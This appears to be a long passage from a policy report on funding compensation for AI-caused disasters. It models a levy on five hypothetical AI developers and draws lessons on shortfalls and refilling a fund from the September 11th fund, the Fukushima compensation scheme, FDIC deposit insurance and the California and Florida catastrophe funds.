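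AI developers would have more money at stake than the companies that paid the oil spill tax. Those companies saved more than $1.5 million a day when the tax lapsed at the end of 2018, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire*. The five AI developers would save about $5.5 million a day if their levy lapsed. Victims of a future disaster could not lobby against the developers, because nobody would know who the victims would be.

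Coal revenue fell because people bought less coal, whereas AI revenue has been growing fast. An AI levy is more likely to lose money through developers moving their income beyond its reach. Suppose C, which has a fifth of the five developers' revenue, moves abroad. If the levy applies only to companies based in the country, it loses $400 million a year. To replace that, the other four would have to pay 1.25 percent of their revenue instead of 1 percent, which would give them more reason to leave too.

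The law could avoid this by taxing sales to customers in the country, wherever the developer is based. The oil spill tax similarly applied to imported petroleum. The coal tax exempts imports, which matters little because Americans import almost no coal. But an AI levy with the same exemption could lose much of its base.

A sales levy would still miss the open models discussed earlier. If D stopped selling its models and published their weights, its $150 million contribution could disappear while more people used its technology. The fund would then have the same problem as the oil spill fund, which covers oil-sands crude even though the tax doesn't. Similarly, a levy on large training runs would miss smaller models, which keep improving. The law should therefore define who pays together with which harms the fund covers, and require regular checks that the two definitions still match.

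Mergers would not reduce a levy set at a fixed percentage of revenue, but an after-loss assessment could raise less. If A caused a disaster, the other four developers would have $120 billion in yearly revenue to pay from. If A had merged with C and the merged company caused the same disaster, only B, D and E would be left to pay, with $80 billion between them.

A bankruptcy can increase a fund's costs and reduce its income at once. If B failed, the fund might have to pay B's victims while losing the $600 million a year that B had contributed. Some of that income would return if B's customers moved to its rivals. The coal fund's experience suggests that harm that appears slowly would be especially difficult to finance, because people might claim for years after the responsible developer had closed. A new AI fund would also take on claims from models released before developers began to contribute,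 if it covered them. Congress could exclude those models, but their victims would then have to seek compensation elsewhere.

Governments can also divert a levy indirectly. If a state already spent $500 million a year preparing for AI disasters, it could let the fund pay for that work and cut its own spending by the same amount, so developers would pay more without making the public any safer. Automatic budget cuts can hold back money that companies have already paid. They withheld $14.3 million of Superfund's tax receipts in fiscal 2025, according to OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, though officials expected to release the money the following year.

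Interest on old debts may use up much of a fund's money. In fiscal 2025, interest made up 59 percent of the black lung fund's costs, so most of its spending went to the Treasury rather than to miners or administration. An AI fund that borrowed heavily after an early disaster could face the same problem and might have little left to save for the next disaster.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Each safeguard below would make a fund's income more dependable but would reduce somebody's freedom to change it.

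| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Cost to flexibility or democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rate changes | Inflation or a shrinking base | Officials or a formula, rather than elected legislators, would set a tax |
| A minimum balance that restarts the levy | Lapses that leave the fund too small | The target could become outdated, and bills might rise when developers were weak |
| No expiry date | Missed renewals and lobbying for delay | Legislators would lose a regular occasion to reconsider the levy |
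| Regular review of who pays | Open models, mergers and poor measures of risk | Developers could not predict their bills, and each review would invite lobbying |
| Money reserved for fixed purposes | Diversion | Officials could not move money to more urgent needs |

Automatic changes to a levy can be simple. The revived Superfund petroleum tax rises with inflation and had reached 18 cents a barrel by 2026. But inflation indexing would not have saved the black lung fund, whose main problem is that companies sell less coal. In 1977 Congress considered letting the Department of Labor set a "premium rate" high enough to finance that fund completely, but it chose fixed rates instead.

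Such a rate could become very high. To cover all the black lung fund's expected costs in fiscal 2027, the tax would have to raise about 2.7 times as much as currently estimated. The rate on underground coal would have to rise from $1.10 to about $3 a ton, assuming the higher price did not reduce sales and Congress removed the cap of 4.4 percent of the coal's price. Today's coal companies would be paying mainly for past borrowing, and some might fail as a result. An adjustable rate works best if officials adjust it early, while enough companies remain to share the cost.

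A minimum balance would be easier to manage. Some state insurance associations charge their members when the association's reserves fall below a set amount. An AI fund could do the same and set the minimum as a share of the worst plausible loss, although developers would press for a low estimate of that loss.

Removing the expiry date would prevent accidental lapses, but a later legislature could still repeal the levy. A permanent levy could also make developers keep paying into a fund that no longer needed the money. Bills in an earlier Congress would have made the oil spill tax permanent and raised it to 10 cents a barrel, but the tax expired in 2025. The fund held $9.6 billion, so opponents could reasonably argue that the oil industry had already paid enough.

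Reserving money for fixed purposes has worked for Superfund's settlements. EPA puts settlement money in separate accounts, each generally restricted to the site for which the polluter paid. These accounts held about $3.7 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, but more than half the sites on the National Priorities List had no such money available. An AI fund with a similar account for each developer would have trouble paying for an unexpected disaster, so reserving the whole fund for victims would make more sense.

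The law could also let the fund spend its income without waiting for a yearly vote, as Congress has allowed EPA to do with Superfund taxes since late 2022. That would protect victims from a budget dispute, but legislators would have less control over how officials used the money. Regular public accounts and outside audits would restore some of that control without delaying payments.

The best compromise for AI may be a levy with no expiry date and a rate that officials can adjust within limits set by the legislature. Suppose those limits were 0.5 and 2 percent of revenue. If C left the fund, officials could raise the rate from 1 to 1.25 percent and still collect $2 billion a year. If A left as well, the remaining three developers would have to pay 2.5 percent, which is above the limit. Legislators would then have to decide whether to charge them more, bring other companies into the fund or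 accept a smaller fund.

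## Who goes unpaid when a loss exceeds the fund?

Even a levy that never lapses can leave victims without full compensation, because one loss may exceed what the fund has saved plus what it can still collect. Suppose the five developers in the running example have contributed for three years and their fund holds $6.24 billion. Developer C's model then causes $40 billion in damage. C pays $10 billion and fails. The other four owe an after-loss assessment, which the law caps at $12 billion and spreads over five yearly instalments of $2.4 billion.

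Victims can share $16.24 billion immediately, or 41 percent of their claims. Each instalment adds 6 percent, so after five years they will have received $28.24 billion, or 71 percent. That leaves $11.76 billion unpaid, even if all four developers pay on time and C's lenders and suppliers take none of its $10 billion.

### Ways to divide too little money

The fund could pay claims in full in the order they arrive, or it could pay the same fraction of every valid claim (pro rata). Paying in order of arrival would favor claimants who can file early. An insurer reclaiming what it has paid its customers files early because it already has lawyers and records. A hospital needs several months to add up the cost of treating casualties, and an injured woman files late, once her doctors know whether she can work again.

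| Claimant | Valid claim | Claims ahead in the queue | Paid under first-come | Paid pro rata at once | Paid pro rata after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $500 million | $5 billion | $500 million at once | $203 million | $353 million |
| Hospital | $40 million | $20 billion | $40 million after two years | $16.2 million | $28.2 million |
| Injured woman | $2 million | $30 billion | Nothing | $812,000 | $1.41 million |

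The first-come rule pays the insurer every dollar and the injured woman nothing. It also pushes people to file before they know what they have lost. Its one advantage is that the fund can start paying before it knows what the claims will total. A pro rata fund has to estimate that total first, and if it estimates $30 billion when the claims come to $40 billion, it will overpay the early claimants.

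Pro rata payment can also leave people with a small share of what they are owed. The United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund, which pays people who hold American court judgments against certain foreign governments, has distributed more than $10 billion, according to The Dallas Express. But claimants whose cases don't concern the September 11th attacks have received 24 percent in total, according to the law firm Akin Gump.

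A third option is to rank claims by type. Suppose the $40 billion consists of $12 billion for deaths and injuries, $18 billion in uninsured losses at hospitals and other businesses, and $10 billion that insurers want back. The fund pays each group in full before it pays the next.

| Type of claim | Total | Paid at once | Paid after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | $12 billion | 100% | 100% |
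| Uninsured losses | $18 billion | 24% | 90% |
| Insurers' claims | $10 billion | 0% | 0% |

The injured woman now gets her $2 million immediately. The hospital waits longer for most of its money but ends up with $36 million, more than it would get pro rata. Insurers bear most of the shortfall, which seems fair because they collected premiums for taking the risk. But an insurer that expects to recover nothing after an AI disaster has another reason to exclude AI from its policies, and its customers would then bear those losses.

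Capping each award reduces the total claims, but who loses depends mainly on the level of the cap. If 6,000 injured people are each owed $2 million, a cap of $1 million removes $6 billion of claims, about half the shortfall. The fund could then pay 83 percent of the remaining claims. The hospital would gain, but the injured woman would get only $831,000, much less than under the plain pro rata rule. A cap of $100 million would not reduce her claim, but it would cut the insurer's by $400 million.

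Delay and borrowing affect only the timing of payments to victims. If the fund borrowed the $10.4 billion that the five instalments are worth today at 5 percent interest, victims could have 67 percent immediately instead of 71 percent after five years. Someone who needs surgery would probably prefer the immediate payment, while an insurer might rather wait. Delay closes the shortfall only if more money is coming. In this example, the four developers would have to keep paying for another five years, which would require almost doubling the $12 billion cap on their assessment.

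The fund could also ask the legislature for enough money to pay everyone in full, but legislators may help some groups much sooner than others.

### The September 11th fund runs short

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) has used several of these methods. Congress created it in 2001 without an overall limit, and it awarded $7.05 billion to 5,560 injured people and bereaved families. Congress reopened it in 2011 for rescue workers, residents and others made ill by the dust and debris, but capped the total. Congress raised the cap to $7.375 billion in 2015, according to *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (Szymendera, 2024).

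The 2015 law required the fund's special master, who decides claims, to stay within the cap, give priority to people with the most debilitating conditions, and check every year whether the money would last. In 2018, the forecast final cost was $7.3 billion, just under the cap. By February 2019, the forecast had risen to between $10.3 billion and $11.9 billion, according to VCF's *Seventh Annual Status Report* (2019). The fund had already awarded $5 billion, and almost 17,000 original claims were still pending.

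Part of the increase came from the fund's own warning, which evidently led many people who might have waited to hurry to file. In October 2018 the special master, Rupa Bhattacharyya, publicly warned that money might run out and asked how to divide what was left. The fund received more than 8,100 claims in the next four months, about as many as it normally received in a year. Rising illness and deaths also contributed.

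Bhattacharyya had said that any cuts would apply only to claims filed after she announced them. The rush made that impossible, and she apologised for "making a promise that I could not keep". From 25 February 2019 the fund cut its calculation of each person's losses by 50 percent for claims submitted by 1 February and by 70 percent for later claims. People with a terminal illness or severe financial hardship qualified for the smaller cut whenever they filed.

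The cuts were larger than those percentages suggest, because the fund still subtracted the full amount of benefits from other sources, such as life insurance. The example below uses invented figures.

| | Before the cuts | With the 50% cut | With the 70% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated loss | $200,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Benefits from other sources | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Award | $140,000 | $40,000 | Nothing |

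A 50 percent cut thus reduces this person's award by 71 percent, and a 70 percent cut eliminates it. A fund could avoid this by subtracting other benefits before applying the cut.

The fund chose percentage cuts so that everyone who filed by the December 2020 deadline would receive something, as most people who commented on the options had wanted. It also kept a reserve for unexpected claims and exceptionally severe cases. People whose claims it had already decided kept their full awards, while later claimants faced cuts to 50 or 30 percent, before subtracting other benefits. If the fund had had the 2019 forecasts from the start, it could have paid everyone between about 61 and 71 percent.

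Congress ended the cuts after five months. In a law signed on 29 July 2019, it promised the fund whatever money it needed and extended the claims deadline to October 2090, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund to End Award Reductions*. The law also required the fund to pay back what it had withheld. *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya* (Bhattacharyya, 2019) reported that this came to $193.7 million for nearly 1,700 people, or about $114,000 each.

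According to VCF (2026), the reopened fund had awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 people by the end of 2025 and was receiving about 900 new claims a month, up from 700 a year earlier. Its awards had already exceeded twice the old cap. The 2019 forecasts may still have been accurate, since they covered only claims filed by the end of 2020, but a forecast with a filing deadline can leave out many later claims.

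Congress's 2019 rescue of the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund is weak evidence that it would help AI victims. The people waiting for money included firefighters and police officers who had responded to the attacks. Ten thousand businesses that lost money through a faulty model would have much less public sympathy, and some victims might live abroad.

### How Japan paid for Fukushima

Japan created a fund for the 2011 Fukushima accident only after it happened. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had little cover. It appears to have received ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contract with the state, according to Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Disbursement from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026), a summary of a company filing. TEPCO now expects compensation to cost ¥13.67 trillion (about $86 billion at spring 2026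 exchange rates), according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). The indemnity would cover about 1.4 percent of that.

The government decided to set up a compensation body that would combine public money with compulsory contributions from power companies, according to Electricity Forum's *TEPCO establishes compensation plan*. The body is now the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, or NDF. Money reaches victims in four steps:

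1. The government gives the NDF special bonds, which pay no interest and which it cannot sell.
2. TEPCO estimates the compensation due in the coming weeks and asks the NDF for whatever exceeds the money it already has.
3. The NDF exchanges bonds for cash, which the government pays from a special energy account.
4. The NDF grants the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims.

The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Debt Management Report 2026* (2026) describes the bonds, and TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2023) shows how a request works. The March 2023 grant was ¥101.8 billion, and by April 2026 the NDF had passed ¥11.48 trillion to TEPCO. The advantage of the arrangement is that payments could begin before the government knew the total.

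The state expects to get its money back from three sources. TEPCO and other power companies pay "general contributions", TEPCO pays an additional special contribution, and the NDF plans to sell its TEPCO shares at a profit, according to RNA News. The other companies did not cause the accident and had not agreed beforehand to share its cost, so Japan in effect imposed an after-loss assessment on them. That is easier with power companies, which cannot move their reactors abroad, than it would be with AI developers.

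Share sales have been the least dependable source of money. According to CNIC, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the government expected profits from selling TEPCO shares to cover about ¥4 trillion of decontamination spending when it had allotted ¥13.5 trillion of bonds. In April 2026, TEPCO's listed shares were worth about ¥1.1 trillion in total. Japan's Board of Audit calculated in November 2026 that the state would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and that this would take 15 years longer if the share price did not change, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). A government that took shares in a failed AI developer would face the same problem.

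The government estimates that the Fukushima accident will cost ¥23.4 trillion in total, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors. It expects TEPCO to bear about ¥17 trillion, according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). Each reactor that TEPCO restarts adds about ¥100 billion to its yearly earnings, so one restarted reactor would take about 170 years to earn that amount. The estimate may also be too low, because the Board of Audit has warned that dismantling could cost much more than planned (Ziegler, *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*, 2026).

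Compensation has also kept growing. In December 2022, more than eleven years after the accident, the government revised its criteria for paying victims. The Japan Times (2023) reports that this revision, along with payments to fishing businesses after TEPCO began releasing treated water into the sea, helped raise the expected cost by ¥1.9 trillion.

Japan's approach avoided the percentage cuts that the September 11th fund imposed, but victims and TEPCO argued about how much each loss was worth. The Japan Times (2018) reported that by March 2018 TEPCO had paid more than ¥8 trillion, about half to residents for mental anguish and half to businesses, and still faced many lawsuits from people who wanted more. Taxpayers have also paid interest on the cash that the government borrows and hands over. The bonds pay no interest and the recovery plan leaves out this cost, so the government loses that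 money even if it eventually recovers every yen it handed over.

### Why funds hold money back for late claims

A fund that pays early victims too generously can leave too little for later ones, as happened with asbestos. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so when American manufacturers went bankrupt because of asbestos claims, courts approved trusts to pay both current victims and people who had not yet fallen ill. The trust for Johns-Manville, a maker of insulation, began paying claims in full in 1988 and ran short of money within about two years. It later paid 10 percent of each claim's value, and then 5 percent. Asbestos trusts now commonly estimate all the claims they will ever receive and pay a percentage of each that their money can sustain.

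An AI fund could do the same. Suppose victims of C's disaster have filed $40 billion of claims, and experts expect another $10 billion to $30 billion over the next ten years. If the fund pays the known victims 71 percent, later ones will get nothing. If it assumes the worst, it can pay everyone:

$28.24 billion ÷ ($40 billion + $30 billion) = 40 percent

The known victims would receive $16 billion at once, which would use almost all the cash available. The fund would keep the developers' $12 billion in instalments for people who claimed later. If only $10 billion of late claims arrived, it could raise everyone's share to 56 percent and send the earlier victims the difference. But this caution would make some people wait years for money they needed immediately, and some might die before receiving it.

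The September 11th fund's list of covered illnesses grew after Congress had set the fund's budget. Congress capped the reopened fund at $2.775 billion in 2011, when the list contained no cancers. The following year, the official who runs the related health programme added more than 60 types of cancer. The programme assumes that mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, takes at least 11 years to develop after exposure, and most solid tumours at least four. An AI fund would need to review its limit whenever it added a new kind of harm.

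Many AI harms may be harder to trace than these illnesses, and delay would make them even harder to prove. A medical chatbot's bad advice might lead to a preventable disease years later, after the patient has lost the conversation and the developer has replaced the model. Some of the legal reforms and proposals that Tran reviews would help victims by presuming that an AI system was defective unless the company shows otherwise.

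The September 11th health programme handles uncertain causes by setting minimum exposure times for different activities and reviewing other cases individually. For example, someone who searched for survivors at the World Trade Center in the first four days qualifies after four hours there, but someone who only passed through Lower Manhattan needs at least 20 hours, unless they were caught in the dust cloud. An AI fund could similarly accept a claim from anyone who had followed a faulty model's advice on a particular drug for a set number of weeks and then developed a known side effect. That would save victims the cost of proving each case, but the fund would also pay some people whom the model had not harmed. It would have to include those payments in its estimate.

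This method needs an identifiable fault and some record of who encountered it. Tran also describes slow cultural, informational and environmental harms from AI. Almost anyone could claim harm from a gradual decline in the quality of public information, and no fund could calculate a sensible percentage for an unlimited number of claimants. A fund should probably exclude such harms and leave them to regulation.

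### What the rules should settle beforehand

Before a disaster, no developer, hospital or insurer knows whether a shortfall would leave it unpaid, so they may find it easier to agree on fair rules. Afterwards, each will lobby for its own claims, and the victims with the most urgent needs will have little time to argue for theirs.

The law should state the most the fund will pay for one event and what happens if claims exceed that limit. To prevent a rush of claims like the one in 2018, it could apply the same payment percentage to everyone harmed by that event, whenever they filed. It should also require the fund to start with a cautious percentage and record each person's full loss. During the 2019 cuts, the September 11th fund did not tell claimants what their full awards would have been. When Congress provided more money, the fund had to notify each of them before it could pay the rest.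 An AI fund should tell victims both the full and reduced amounts from the start, so they know what they are still owed.

Ranking injury claims first, uninsured losses second and insurers' claims last would protect the people least able to wait. A court or independent official could adjust the order in unusual cases, much as a federal court can under the American nuclear scheme. But the law should set the default order, because the September 11th fund was told to favour the most debilitating conditions and one official still had to choose among many possible cuts within a few months.

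Interim payments would cost little compared with their value to victims. TEPCO initially paid about 80,000 evacuees a total of ¥50 billion, or roughly ¥625,000 each. If the AI fund advanced $50,000 to each of the 6,000 injured people in the example, it would spend $300 million, less than 2 percent of its available cash. It could subtract each advance from the final award. Even if all of those claims later failed, the other victims would lose less than a cent per dollar.

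The hardest choice is whether victims may still sue for the unpaid part. People who accept an award from the September 11th fund must give up the right to sue airlines, building owners and almost everyone else, though they can still sue anyone who knowingly took part in the terrorism. In return, they get money without proving that a company was careless. That bargain looked much worse in 2019, when the fund offered some claimants 30 percent of their calculated losses.

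Fukushima's victims kept the right to sue, but their lawsuits took years. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that high courts ordered TEPCO to pay damages but found the state not liable, and that the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits in January 2026. Another 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO for an undisclosed sum in August 2026 and dropped their claims against the government, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). Their lawyers called the sum "not sufficient", and the group's leader said they had accepted it because they could not endure any more exhaustion.

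An AI fund could let victims keep the unpaid part of their claims. The injured woman who had received $1.41 million of her $2 million could still claim the other $588,000. C would have nothing left to pay her, but she might recover some of it from a business that had used C's model carelessly or from C's directors and their insurers. The law would have to bar her from suing the other four developers for the balance, or their $12 billion cap would not limit their liability. If the law also barred claims against everyone else, the fund would protect companies that had contributed nothing to it.

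## How is cover restored for the next loss?

A fund that pays for one catastrophe may have nothing left for the next. In the last example, developer C's disaster used up the $6.24 billion that the five developers had saved, and the other four owed the legal maximum. If developer B caused a second disaster a year later, its victims might have little to rely on beyond B's own assets.

### A limit for each event, each year or the life of the fund

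The amount that victims of a second catastrophe can claim depends partly on the kind of limit the law sets. A per-event limit caps the payment for each catastrophe and starts afresh with the next one. The American nuclear scheme works this way, since each damaged reactor triggers a separate charge. A yearly limit caps the total for all of one year's losses, as the $100 billion ceiling does in the terrorism insurance programme. A lifetime limit caps the total paid over the fund's whole existence.

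The table compares them for a fund with a $10 billion limit. In this example, AI models cause two losses of $8 billion each in the first year and a third loss in the second year.

| The $10 billion limit applies to | Paid in year 1 | Paid in year 2 | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each event | $16 billion | $8 billion | Nothing |
| Each year | $10 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| The life of the fund | $10 billion | Nothing | $14 billion |

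Victims do best under the per-event limit, but somebody has to raise $24 billion in two years. Developers would prefer the lifetime limit because they would know the most they could ever owe.

The same question applies to the $12 billion cap on the four developers' after-loss assessment. If the cap applies to each event and B fails in the second year, A, D and E would owe $4.8 billion a year for the two disasters together, or 4.8 percent of their combined revenue. A yearly cap of $2.4 billion would halve that, but B's victims would have to share the money with C's or wait four years while C's are paid. Under a lifetime cap, B's victims would get nothing from the assessment.

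### Repaying the loan and refilling the fund

C's disaster left $11.76 billion of valid claims unpaid. If the fund borrowed that sum at 5 percent, it could pay C's victims in full and repay the loan from later contributions. Because C has failed and no longer contributes its $400 million a year, the fund would have $1.6 billion a year for repayment. Repaying the loan would take more than nine years, compared with about seven at the previous $2 billion a year. Only then could the fund start saving for another disaster.

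The next table shows how soon the fund could again cover the industry's whole $9 billion layer if the four surviving developers have $160 billion in yearly revenue, savings earn 4 percent, and no further claims arrive.

| Choice | Yearly contribution | Loan repaid in | Layer restored in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rate at 1% of revenue and repay the loan first | $1.6 billion | Year 10 | Year 15 |
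| Raise the rate to 1.25% | $2.0 billion | Year 8 | Year 12 |
| Raise the rate to 2% | $3.2 billion | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| Keep 1%, but halve the layer to $4.5 billion | $1.6 billion | Year 10 | Year 13 |
| Keep 1%, and split it between the loan and savings until the layer is full | $1.6 billion | Year 17 | Year 10 |
| Keep 1%, borrow nothing and leave C's victims with 71% | $1.6 billion | No loan | Year 6 |

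Doubling the rate cuts the wait by more than half, but the four developers also owe $2.4 billion a year in after-loss assessments for the first five years. They would therefore pay 3.5 percent of revenue in total while customers and lenders were still nervous. Halving the layer saves only two years because the loan causes most of the delay.

Splitting the contributions between loan repayment and savings looks better than repaying the loan first. The fund would have some savings after a year and a full layer five years sooner. It would pay about $3.9 billion more in interest, though its savings would earn part of that back. Lenders would have to agree to the split in advance, since they would rather be repaid first.

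The last row restores cover fastest, but it leaves the first victims underpaid. A fund that refuses to borrow for its current victims would give developers' neighbours and customers little reason to trust its promise to pay for the next loss. Legislators may still find this option tempting, because C's victims would be asking for money while the next disaster's victims would still be unknown and might never exist.

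### How American deposit insurance kept its promise

The FDIC's fund for insuring American bank deposits fell below zero during a wave of 489 bank failures between 2008 and 2013. According to *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the agency's history of the crisis, the fund had entered the crisis with thin reserves. From 1996 to 2006, the law barred the FDIC from charging healthy banks as long as the fund held at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. As a result, at least 90 percent of banks paid nothing during years when they could easily have afforded to.

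According to the FDIC's accounts, the fund's balance fell from $17.3 billion at the end of 2008 to minus $20.9 billion a year later, despite a one-off charge of $5.5 billion in September 2009. Insured depositors still got their money promptly.

The FDIC's fund could have a negative balance and still hold cash, because the FDIC subtracts the expected cost of future bank failures from the fund's assets before it has to pay for them. By the end of 2009, it expected those failures to cost $44 billion. But its cash had fallen from more than $53 billion in mid-2008 to just under $30 billion a year later, and officials predicted that from early 2010 they would need more than they had.

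The FDIC made banks pay more than three years of contributions in advance. On 30 December 2009 it collected $45.7 billion, covering the last quarter of that year and 2010 through 2012. Banks could record the payment as an asset and recognize the expense gradually, so it did not immediately reduce their profits or capital. They also had cash to spare. Even after paying, they held 8 percent of their assets in cash and balances at other banks, compared with an average of 5 percent before the crisis.

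The early payments gave the FDIC more time, and its month-end cash never again fell below $34 billion. They did not make the fund richer, and the Journal of Accountancy noted at the time that the fund's balance would not initially change because the FDIC had yet to earn the money. The agency also reduced its immediate spending by sharing later losses with the buyers of failed banks.

The FDIC could also borrow from the Treasury if the banks' money ran short. In 2009 Congress raised the limit from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily to $500 billion. The agency did not use this credit line, partly because banks would have had to repay any loan with interest, and partly because it wanted to keep the line for unforeseen losses. It had borrowed from another part of the Treasury in the early 1990s, when its debt peaked at $15 billion, and repaid that in full by August 1993.

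The fund's balance turned positive in the second quarter of 2011, although the FDIC had expected it to stay negative for several years. The agency later refunded $5.7 billion of unused advance payments, according to American Banker's *Banks Have the FDIC's Back in Times of Need*. The FDIC had been able to honor its guarantee because it had cash, a large credit line and the legal power to charge thousands of surviving banks.

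An AI fund could copy the first two of these more easily than the third. If the four surviving developers paid three years of contributions in advance, the fund would get $4.8 billion at once, enough to cover just over half the industry's layer. It would then receive no regular contributions for three years, and a second disaster during that time could leave it with nothing. Collecting early works best when the payers have spare cash and the fund expects its losses to slow down.

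The FDIC's original plan also gave it five years to bring reserves back to 1.15 percent of insured deposits. The agency extended this to seven years and then eight, to avoid raising charges sharply while banks were weak. Congress later raised the minimum to 1.35 percent and set a deadline of September 2020. FDIC researchers studied losses from 1950 to 2010 and concluded that steady, moderate charges would have kept the fund positive only if it had held more than 2 percent before each crisis. The agency adopted 2 percent as its long-term target.

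Banks faced another special charge after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The government protected all of the two banks' depositors, including those with more than the insured limit of $250,000. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that this extra protection cost $16.3 billion and planned to collect it over two years, starting in 2024. It exempted the first $5 billion of each bank's uninsured deposits, so large banks, which had generally benefited most from the rescue, paid almost everything.

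### California's second account

Deposit insurance has no lifetime limit, because banks must replace whatever the fund loses. The California Wildfire Fund was closer to a single pot of money. It has no end date and lasts until its money runs out, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees it. The fund reimburses three power companies, Pacific Gas & Electric, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, for damage from fires that their equipment causes. Each company pays the first $1 billion of its claims each year.

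Under a 2019 law, the fund was to receive about $21 billion, roughly half from the companies' shareholders and half from their customers. Shareholders put in $7.5 billion at the start and have added $300 million a year. Until 2036, customers pay about $900 million a year through a charge on their electricity bills. The state lent $2 billion to get the fund started, and the fund had repaid it by April 2023. By June 2026, shareholders had contributed $9.6 billion and customers $5.1 billion.

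For five years the fund faced only modest claims, from two PG&E fires in 2019 and 2021, for which it had paid $1.13 billion by mid-2026. Then, in January 2025, the Eaton fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles. The official investigation was still open in mid-2026, but the leading theory was that an idle Edison power line started it. Edison had settled one claim, which was enough to bring the fire within the fund's coverage.

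The California Wildfire Fund (2025) warned that the claims could exhaust it, and a year later officials still did not know whether they would. Estimates of insured losses from the Eaton fire alone ranged from $7 billion to $22.8 billion, while the fund had about $14.1 billion left after its liabilities. Uninsured losses would add to the total, but two insurers had settled with Edison for an average of about 55 cents on the dollar.

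In September 2025, before the answer was known, legislators passed SB 254, which closed the original account to later fires and created a second one for them, worth up to $18 billion.

| Source of the second account | Amount | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Charges on customers' bills | $9.0 billion | 2036 to 2045 |
| Companies' yearly contributions | $5.1 billion | 2029 to 2045 |
| Extra contribution from the companies | $3.9 billion | Only if claims are likely to exhaust the account |

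In August 2026 this account was still empty. If a large fire started early in 2027, the fund would have to borrow against money due many years later. The money in the first two rows adds up to $14.1 billion, but at 5 percent interest it would support only about $7.5 billion of borrowing at the start of 2027. The officials planning the finances also wanted legislators to confirm that the fund could pledge the companies' future contributions to lenders.

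They hoped to start the funding process before another fire. Their power to do so expires at the end of 2028, and they expected bonds to cost less if the legal arrangements were already in place. An AI fund should make the same arrangements before it needs to borrow.

Estimates of how long California's money will last are much less certain than they look. The California Catastrophe Response Council papers cite a model in which the fund would need $36 billion, twice the size of the second account, to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years. Edison and PG&E still assumed a life of 20 years in their own accounting, and San Diego Gas & Electric assumed 25, but Edison said it had no new information that would change its estimate.

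The fund's officials did not expect it to run out within three years. That forecast offers limited reassurance because claims from large fires take years to settle, and PG&E's two fires will have taken roughly five to seven. A fund can therefore have plenty of cash while owing all of it to people whose claims are still in progress. The three-year forecast also relied on the second account, which had not yet received any money.

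More money may come from the companies. If state regulators decide that a company acted imprudently, it must repay some or all of what the fund paid for its fire. PG&E could owe nothing or the whole amount for its two fires, and regulators had scheduled a proposed decision for November 2026. Any surplus in the old account moves to the new one. An AI fund could use the repayment rule to recover money from careless developers, but only from those still in business, so it would get nothing from C.

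### Florida counts the next season too

Florida created its Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993, after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers. The fund reimburses home insurers for part of their hurricane losses above a retention. It builds up cash from the premiums they pay and can borrow after a storm. To repay the debt, the state adds a surcharge to most property and casualty policies, including car insurance.

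Drivers in the north of the state can therefore pay for damaged houses in Miami. After the storms of 2004 and 2005, the surcharge began at 1 percent of premiums in 2007, rose to 1.3 percent in 2011 and ended in 2015. At the higher rate, someone with a $2,000 car policy paid $26 a year. Spreading the cost this widely kept each bill small, but people who had never bought hurricane cover also had to pay.

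Florida law limits the surcharge to 6 percent of premiums for one season's losses and 10 percent for all seasons together. If one season used the full 6 percent, only 4 percent would remain for the next. Officials therefore estimate separately what the fund could pay this season and next season. The fund's payout limit is normally $17 billion a season, and it can rise only if the fund could also pay $17 billion the next season.

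For the five AI developers, the same pair of estimates would show a drop in cover that a single figure of $18 billion would hide. Just before C's disaster, their fund could have raised $18.24 billion from its savings and the capped assessment. After using all of that, it could have offered the next year's victims only the $1.6 billion in new contributions, or nothing if lenders had first claim on them.

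A surcharge on AI customers could help fill the gap. At 1 percent of the four surviving developers' sales, it would raise another $1.6 billion a year. Florida can rely on such charges because residents who own cars must insure them. But a business that resented paying for C's disaster could avoid the AI surcharge by switching to a foreign developer or running an open model on its own computers.

### May developers operate while the fund is empty?

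California's power companies have kept their lines running while the second account is empty, because cutting off electricity would cause great harm. Serizawa (2025), director of the office that represents the state's utility customers, warned that if the fund ran out of money, victims could have to claim from the companies, which would try to pass the cost on to customers and might seek bankruptcy protection.

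A government would face a harder choice with AI. If a disaster big enough to need the whole layer has a 1 percent chance each year, the chance of one is about 14 percent during a 15-year recovery and 7 percent during a seven-year one. The risk could be highest early in the recovery, because criminals who learned from C's disaster might try the same technique on another developer's model before anyone had fixed the weakness.

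Shutting down all four surviving developers would remove much of that risk. It would also disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on their models and stop the revenue needed to pay the fund's debts. Together, the four developers owe $4.0 billion a year in contributions and assessments. A shutdown lasting several years could bankrupt the companies that are supposed to restore the cover.

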